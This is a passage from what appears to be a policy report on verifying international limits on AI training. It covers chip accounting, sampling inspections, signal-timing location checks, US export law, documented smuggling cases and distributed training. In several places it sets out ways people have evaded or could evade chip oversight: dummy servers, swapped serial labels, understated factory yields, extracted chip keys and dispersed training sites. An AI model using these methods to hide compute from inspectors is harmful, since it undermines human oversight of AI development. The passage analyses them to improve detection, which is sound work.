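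The same records become much more useful once investigators have a suspect. Suppose an informant names a warehouse, and a manufacturer's delivery records show that four 100-megavolt-ampere transformers went there. An ordinary warehouse uses a few megawatts at most, so the owner would have to explain why it needed equipment that can supply up to 400 megawatts. The delivery would also be hard to deny, because a transformer of that size weighs around 100 tons or more and usually needs a special permit to travel by road.

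## Can AI chips be counted from the factory to the data center?

Almost nobody buys an AI chip for anything except AI, whereas an electrical transformer can serve a hospital or a data center. Few companies can make AI chips, and each finished chip has a serial number. A government could therefore try to list every chip and look for any that go missing. This should work well for new chips whose makers cooperate, but it works much less well for chips bought before the list existed or chips that a country makes for itself.

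### Why track chips

Scher and colleagues think a limit on training is practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The industry is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones designed outside China. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, though the Chinese company CXMT is developing its own.

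The closest substitute for a data center AI chip is a graphics card for video games. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that rules for data centers would work only if ordinary chips offered no loophole. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, performs about a sixth as many 16-bit operations per second in training as an H100. Replacing the 290,000 H100s of a 10^27 FLOP run would take about 1.7 million cards, and the cards alone would draw nearly 800 MW. In practice they would also be slower, because they have less memory and slower connections to each other. But a 10^24 FLOP run would need only about 1,700 cards, a small order when tens of millions are sold each year.

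### From wafer to server

A chip is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 cm across with room for a little over 60 chips of the H100's size. The factory tests the chips and discards the bad ones. If 45 per wafer work, 290,000 chips require about 6,400 wafers. A factory that starts 25,000 wafers a month starts that many in about eight days.

| Step | Who does it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers started, share of chips that work |
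| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few contractors | Serial numbers, test results, stacks used |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro and others | Which chips are in which server |
| Distribution | Distributors and resellers | Invoices, export licenses, customs declarations |
| Installation | Data center operators | Delivery receipts, warranty claims, software logs |

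Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is the best place to start a list of chips because it produces a finished unit that inspectors can identify. Inspectors can also check the list against memory shipments. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 290,000 H100s use 1.45 million. If a packaging plant had received 1.45 million more stacks than its reported output required, its owner would have to show where they went.

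Chips become harder to track after server assembly. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who studied ways of locating chips. Feldgoise explained that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American police cannot easily intervene.

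A policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. BIS also has very few resources for tracking them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chip companies used to send employees to watch a production run and accompany every crate to its destination, which is expensive. Accounting for millions of chips at every stage is also hard, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes.

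Outsiders can trace some of the chips' movements. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify likely routes into China. Such work can expose a particular buyer, but it doesn't produce a total count of chips.

### The balance and its errors

Chip accounting gets its total from a subtraction:

unexplained chips = produced − known losses − found at known sites

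The answer is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can exceed it. The table uses invented figures for a country that should have about 10 million H100-equivalents. Each error is one standard deviation, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes the errors are independent.

| | Chips | Error, seen from outside | Error with makers' records |
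|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | almost 0 |
| Known losses | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Found at known sites | 9,200,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 | 590,000 | 320,000 |

An outside analyst could not tell whether 500,000 chips were missing or none were. The chipmakers' serial numbers remove the largest error, but the remaining error is still larger than a hidden cluster of 290,000 chips. To reduce it further, inspectors would have to count the chips at known sites instead of estimating them.

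Inspectors would also need evidence of chip losses. Faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run 148 times in 54 days, a rate of about 6% of its chips a year. Technicians could probably repair many of those chips. An owner who wanted unlisted chips could report working ones as scrap, so inspectors would have to see the reported scrap before anyone destroyed it.

Estimates of real production have errors at least as large as those in the table. Nvidia took in about $43 billion from data center computing products, not counting networking equipment, in the quarter that ended in October 2025. That is about 960,000 chips at an average price of $45,000, or 1.23 million at $35,000. Each chip is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the difference of 270,000 chips is about 680,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty in one quarter's sales is therefore more than twice what the 10^27 run needs.

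Nvidia's public statements are not enough to establish how many chips it has shipped. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell-generation GPUs in four quarters. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon, and Huang was counting those separately, so customers had received about 3 million packages. An analyst who missed this would overestimate the number of packages by a factor of two, even without any attempt at deception.

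The uncertainty is similar worldwide. If Epoch AI's 15.7 GW of known sites are between 30% and 79% of the total, and the remaining chips are about as efficient as the ones at those sites, the world has about 20 to 52 GW. The difference between the low and high estimates could include more than 80 hidden sites of 380 MW each.

Huawei's output is harder to estimate because Huawei publishes less. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. The two figures may not count the same chips, since SemiAnalysis included those Huawei assembled from stockpiled silicon made by TSMC. Still, the difference is as much as 450,000 H100-equivalents.

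Epoch AI's more recent figures can be used to try the balance on a real chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the 105,000 at Horinger are about 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 950,000. That leaves about 850,000 elsewhere, equal to about 640,000 H100s. Most are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centers, and Epoch AI may have located some of them. But a foreign government working from these numbers could not rule out a hidden cluster twice the size of the one in the example.

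Chips can also be in storage, outside any data center. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips could perform two 10^27 FLOP training runs at once. Stored chips use no power and give off no heat, so satellites and electricity meters would not detect them. The seller's records are the best evidence that they exist, and a full account would need a separate line for chips in storage or in transit.

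### Checking a list by sampling

Once a government or company has declared its chips, inspectors don't need to look at every one. Suppose a site lists 100,000 chips and 1,500 of them, or 1.5%, are not there. If an inspector picks one entry at random, there is a 98.5% chance that the chip is present. The chance that every chip is present in n random picks is 0.985 multiplied by itself n times. For any missing share f:

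chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1.5%, about 200 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks depends on the missing share and hardly at all on the length of the list, so 200 checks would also be enough for a list of 10 million chips if 150,000 were missing. Sampling can therefore find large gaps with few checks but needs many more to find small ones. The next table assumes a national list of 10 million H100s from which someone secretly removes just enough for a 100-day run.

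| Size of the run | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | about 100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | about 10,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | about 100,000 |

The formula assumes that inspectors choose the entries themselves, after the owner can no longer change the list or move any chips. It also assumes that each check is reliable. If dummy hardware fooled inspectors half the time, they would need about 400 checks instead of 200. Inspectors could prevent this by having each chip sign a random number with a secret key stored inside it, which a dummy could not do. Nvidia's data center chips already have such keys, and its monitoring service uses this kind of check.

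A hundred chips picked at random from a national list might be at dozens of sites. To limit travel, inspectors would rather visit a few sites and check many chips at each, but then the formula no longer applies. If all the missing chips belong to one site out of 100 and inspectors visit 10, they have a 10% chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they check. A remote check avoids this problem because it can reach chips at every site on the same day.

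Neither kind of check would catch chips that were never on the list. Someone who diverted 290,000 chips before registration would pass every inspection, since all the listed chips would be in place. Sampling therefore has to be combined with the balance, because only the balance can show that a list is too short. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* separates these jobs in the same way, treating getting chips to undeclared places, hosting them there, and tampering with chips at known places as three violations that inspectors would have to detect.

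### Timing a signal

A chip's owner could give a false address, so regulators would like evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so:

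greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

This works out to 100 km per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can delay the answer but cannot make the signal go faster than light in fiber. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might only be due to a bad network.

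IAPS considers this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. It works best when the forbidden country is far away, because near a border a few hundred kilometers of uncertainty could cover both sides. The key inside the chip also has to stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai.

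Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and electronic methods such as GPS and signal timing. They found that only physical inspections and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. Tavenner also reports that signal timing has serious limitations.

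The timing check can't locate a chip that doesn't respond because its owner has unplugged it or runs it in a cluster with no outside connection, which is a particular problem for detecting secret training. Someone then has to find out in person whether the chip is broken, in storage or in a hidden building. The rules therefore need to make prolonged silence a reason for inspection, and the regulator needs to know which chips should be responding. This is one reason IAPS suggests combining the timing check with a central registry, which would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location and be updated at every sale. The registry alone would not be enough, because it would contain only unverified claims.

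### The law and the practice in late 2026

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location checks or similar safeguards on advanced AI chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Legis1.

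The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the main requirements, but the committee's March 2026 version gives it up to a year. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists several checks that the government could put in place in about that time. The bill also lets the department choose the method, and "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises would be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The objection is mathematically correct, since the sampling formula fails if owners can prepare for the check.

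In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the act would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Congress was still considering chip legislation on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The same day, Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

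Three days earlier, ahead of the law, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds, must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. When Nvidia first described the tool in 2025, it was optional and meant mainly to help operators monitor the health of their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), software on each server reports which chips it contains, and the system estimates where the chips are from these reports and communication delays. The records can support BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

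Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers a growing number of GPUs, now more than 100,000. That is about 3% of the Blackwell packages it shipped in their first four quarters. The new requirement doesn't apply to American data centers or to companies that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler would not install the software, but a neocloud whose chips stopped reporting would have to explain why. Nvidia can also withhold business from companies that refuse monitoring, and in Southeast Asia it reportedly makes monitoring a condition of official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

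The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated signal timing on H100s, which makes Foster's account plausible.

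A better objection to location checks is that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check can still show that a chip is missing from where it should be, which is what matters for chip accounting.

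R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that putting the act into the defense bill has inhibited debate about it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A timing check doesn't require a remote off switch, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily verify that an American chip lacks one. The same distrust would complicate a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

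### Chips on nobody's list

Millions of chips were already in use before anyone proposed tracking them. IAPS thinks software alone can add signal timing to existing chips, so some could join a registry later. Owners with something to hide would refuse the update, so inspectors would need the other methods that Scher and colleagues propose for locating chips. Sales records should be the most useful of these for large purchases, since a company that bought 50,000 H100s in 2024 would have to produce the chips or say who has them now. Small lots that passed through several resellers would be much harder to trace.

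Unlisted chips could still be used for covert training years from now. The old chips will become a tiny share of the world's stock as production grows, but 290,000 unlisted H100s could perform the same 10^27 FLOP run in 2030 as today. Even if 6% broke down each year and nobody repaired them, nearly three-quarters would still work after five years.

Chips that a country makes for itself are harder for a foreign observer to count. There is no export license or customs declaration, and the factory, the designer and the buyer may all answer to the same government. China's domestic chip industry will probably keep growing even when American chips are available. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the American decision to sell H200s to China does not appear to have changed China's push for a domestic supply.

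Without records, analysts must estimate Chinese production from factory capacity, imported machines and memory supply. The most uncertain figure is the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. That increase would nearly double the number of working chips from the same number of wafers, without any change visible in satellite images.

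Under a treaty, inspectors could count wafers inside the factory, but the factory could still hide many chips by understating its yield. To match 290,000 H100s, Huawei would need about 390,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two processors, and a wafer has room for about 80 processors, so at a 40% yield Huawei would need about 24,000 wafers, or 1,000 a month for two years. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month could produce that many unreported chips by reporting a 38% yield when the real one was 40%. Inspectors would have to count the rejects as well as the finished chips, and test some of the rejects to confirm they don't work.

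A secret factory could be small too, because 1,000 wafers a month is far below the output of most commercial plants. It would still need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and dozens of other specialized tools, as well as spare parts, very pure chemicals and experienced engineers. It would also need about 3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, because each 910C uses eight. A government that wanted unlisted chips would probably find it easier to divert some from a known factory.

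Outsiders have noticed attempts at secrecy in the chip industry before. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned its members that Huawei had bought at least two chip factories and was building at least three more under other companies' names. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, where some staff worked under false names, had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The prototype was finished by early 2025 and stayed secret for most of the year, until people who knew about the project revealed it.

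## What has chip smuggling shown about detection?

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken them there. This trade is the nearest thing to a real test of supply-chain monitoring, because the smugglers had good reasons to hide while several governments, Nvidia and journalists were looking for them. The searchers noticed the largest flows, though often late, and they seldom learned which building the chips ended up in.

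### The rules

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slightly weaker versions of its A100 and H100 that it could still sell there, and BIS banned those a year later. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, came under a license requirement in April 2025, which the government relaxed in July. The government has since decided to allow sales of the H200, but the newer Blackwell chips remain restricted.

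For much of this time, exporters could send restricted chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, so BIS had no application to check. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

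The same rule covers renting. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing, equal to about 760 H100s in the units BIS uses. That many H100s would draw only about 1 MW, too little for a satellite to detect reliably, so BIS will have to rely on contracts and customer lists.

### How many chips got through

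By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the true total is higher, with a median estimate of 660,000 and a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and enough for two 10^27 FLOP training runs at once, although the chips went to many buyers.

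Two cases make up almost 90% of the visible total. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the company's imports with the chips at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 there. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or somewhere that Nvidia didn't look, so Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

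Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from chips leaving legal channels:

smuggled chips = reported chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's interval is wide almost entirely because the detection rate is uncertain, as a rough version of the calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after a 20% reduction for inaccurate reports. If investigators and journalists have noticed a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total is about 600,000. If they have noticed 80%, it is 190,000, and if they have noticed 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

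Nobody has measured the rate at which chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on tax evasion, where it uses a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, where it uses 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it still relies on an analogy with other crimes.

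The resale estimate is based on dealers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for companies that arranged their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure of 660,000 is a weighted average of the resale and diversion simulations, with more weight on diversion.

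The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of reports, and two ranges that each span a factor of nine or ten are likely to overlap anyway. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, which is slightly too confident for an interval that starts at 290,000.

### Earlier estimates

Forecasts made before chip smuggling grew were far too low. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited, with larger quantities possible later. In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated an even chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their 2025 paper for the think tank CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred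 thousand.

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 simulation covers two smuggling routes, one in which many small dealers buy chips through shell companies and one in which a real cloud company buys in bulk and passes on part of its stock. They gave the bulk route only about a 20% chance of having been a major one in 2024. Yet most of the chips in Epoch AI's list of cases went through two large buyers, which suggests that researchers working from news reports about dealers had underestimated the bigger operations.

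An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the medians looks like this:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were powerful Blackwells. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the three similar chip counts don't independently confirm one another.

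Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers. Among sellers who said how much stock they had, those selling servers had an average of 1,200 GPUs and those selling single cards had 400. If those averages held for every listing, about 100,000 H100s would have been for sale in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and sellers may have advertised the same stock twice, so the listings are good evidence that a market existed but poor evidence of its size.

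### Two records of the same shipment

When goods move from one country to another, both countries' customs services record them. If the two totals differ widely, some of the goods may have left under a false description or without a declaration.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have much less reason to mislead Chinese officials than Malaysian ones because China does not ban the chips, which would explain why China's figure is larger. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

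The gap could also have innocent causes. Malaysia might not count servers that only change ships in its ports as exports, while China might still record them as coming from Malaysia. Many servers contain no AI chips. CFR, an American think tank, points out that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted comparisons between Chinese and American figures. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, attributes part of the mismatch to underreported American imports, a problem unrelated to chips.

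Still, the value of servers China reports importing from Malaysia is more than six times what Malaysia reports exporting to China. CFR calculates that American and Chinese records of their trade from 2018 to 2024 differ by only 1.3% overall, although larger gaps in particular years partly cancel out. Gaps for a single product can be much larger than for all trade, so the server discrepancy justifies an investigation but does not prove $3.2 billion of smuggling.

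A sudden rise in trade is weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building large data centers, and buyers had a reason to stock up before new American rules took effect. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips.

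National totals don't identify anyone. For that, investigators need records of individual shipments or purchases. Kondi, writing for the nonprofit C4ADS, used three kinds:

- **Chinese government purchasing records.** Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These records name the buyer, which is rare. However, a supplier could have imported some chips before the ban, or could have failed to deliver what the contract promised.
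- **Southeast Asian trade data.** Kondi found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. A customs description can be wrong, and a few shipments might have been returns or repairs.
- **Company records.** These show who owns Megaspeed, including people who may have ties to China. Foreign ownership is not evidence that any chips moved.

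The 50 shipments are worth about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. An earlier search of trade data by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a research group, found six shipments worth $642,060 in total. Kondi says the C4ADS findings almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. A shipment that both customs services recorded as another product would not appear in this kind of search or in the comparison of server totals.

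### What gave the smugglers away

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Supermicro's cofounder Wally Liaw and two others with diverting servers to China. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that $510 million worth went on to China (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Epoch AI notes that these shipments took place in April and May 2025, ten months before the charges. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Willy Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026, and his plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information if they ask.

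According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers. An inspector could have noticed this by comparing its orders with the floor space and electricity at its sites. Instead, the inspections relied on seeing the machines. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, enough for about 17,000 chips, but prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that inspectors saw nonworking dummies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a recording captured Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers in December, the night before a Commerce Department inspection.

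Even two thousand successful checks cannot show that the boxes contain real chips if each check only confirms that a box has the right label. Checking the secret keys inside the chips would have exposed the dummies immediately.

Real chips can also pass an inspection and then be moved. Grunewald and Fist describe an order for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, that a Chinese company placed through a broker in Malaysia. The order was so large that Nvidia required a site visit. The chips were initially in a Malaysian data center, as Nvidia's staff would expect, but went to China weeks later. The case became public because the broker talked to journalists. Those chips could have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little more than 100 days of computing.

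The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation can take even after an early warning. The Commerce Department's monitoring flagged the company in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person.

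In November 2026 the location of all Megaspeed's chips was still in dispute. Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent hardware abroad, and Singapore had charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled the case (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

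Smaller smugglers left more obvious mismatches. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, had never completed a real-estate deal, but it received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 A100s. Agents stopped another 50 H200s. Hao Global, a Texas company involved in $160 million of exports and attempted exports, had "virtually no assets or resources", according to a prosecutor quoted by Dennis. A basic check of either buyer's business would have raised questions.

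Such checks are less useful when the seller's own staff are involved. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Blackwell chips. The prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the "central figure" and allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

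Public accounts of these cases mostly trace the hardware only as far as China or a Chinese broker. That may be enough to convict someone of violating export controls, but a treaty inspector would still have to find the data center.

### How hard anyone was looking

American enforcement was weak for the size of the trade. BIS spent about $55 million in 2024 on export enforcement for all controlled products, including those going to Russia. The Supermicro servers alone cost 45 times as much. One BIS officer was responsible for inspections, investigations and outreach across Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist. In May 2024 the agency reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and China also limited what it could investigate in China.

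Companies had little incentive to find out more. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, so asking fewer questions reduces its legal risk. BIS can impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist say it has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

They suggest some fairly cheap improvements. Owners would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips move abroad or change hands abroad within three months. Informants would receive 10 to 30% of any penalty, as they do under an American program for financial fraud. BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and an informant's share of a fine that size would be $30 million to $90 million. Many people handle a large shipment, and a reward like that might persuade one of them to report it.

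### Would a treaty do better?

The case for optimism is that investigators detected a lot of smuggling without the powers a treaty could provide. Treaty inspectors could get makers' sales records routinely, whereas the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed only in the year after its investigation began. Inspectors could also repeat visits at short notice, use electronic checks that dummy hardware cannot pass, and work inside China, where BIS mostly could not. If, as Epoch AI guesses, a badly funded system detected about a quarter of the smuggling, a well-funded one should detect considerably more.

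Much of the evidence against smugglers existed because they were running a business. They needed customers, so they advertised and talked to reporters. They used banks and courts in countries that wanted to stop them, and some agreed to plead guilty. A government diverting chips for its own project would not need dealers or advertisements, so there would be no resale evidence. It could also alter its customs records, delay inspectors and threaten anyone who talked. The useful discrepancy between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures would disappear too if both governments cooperated.

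A state could also do more with the same number of chips. A single government program with 290,000 smuggled H100s could perform the 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days, while hundreds of companies sharing that many chips cannot easily perform one large training run. The Supermicro charges came ten months after the shipments they describe, and by then such a program could have finished its run and started another. Detection that slow might still deter a state that fears sanctions, but it would not prevent the training.

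A state that has to buy its chips abroad relies on the same manufacturers and shipping companies as a smuggler does, and a shortfall of hundreds of thousands of chips would probably attract attention, as Megaspeed's did. Smuggling cases are little help in judging whether a state that makes its own chips would be detected. All the cases that Grunewald and Fist had found by mid-2025 involved Nvidia chips, so they don't show whether anyone would notice Huawei chips going missing inside China.

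## Does a large training run have to happen in one place?

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are all at one site. Researchers have found ways to reduce these exchanges and have trained medium-sized models on chips in many places. Spreading out a run makes each building harder to find, but it takes more chips and more people, who also leave evidence.

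### Why developers prefer one site

A leading model is too big for one chip, so developers split the work. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. At every step, each group calculates how the numbers in the model should change. The groups then average their results, and all the copies make the same update before the next step begins.

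Fast links keep the chips from spending most of their time waiting. Within a server, chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center exchange tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. An internet connection might carry a few hundred megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers. The time for one exchange is roughly:

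exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the factor of 2 accounts for sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, each exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

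A single site is also easier to run, because the same technicians can maintain all the chips, fewer long-distance links can fail, and the developer needs only one set of local permits.

### Training with fewer exchanges

In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups merge their results. An early version, local SGD, averages these copies. If the groups merge every 500 steps instead of every step, they send a five-hundredth as much data.

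In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which merges the copies differently:

average change = average over all groups of (group's model − last shared model)

new shared model = last shared model + step size × average change + momentum

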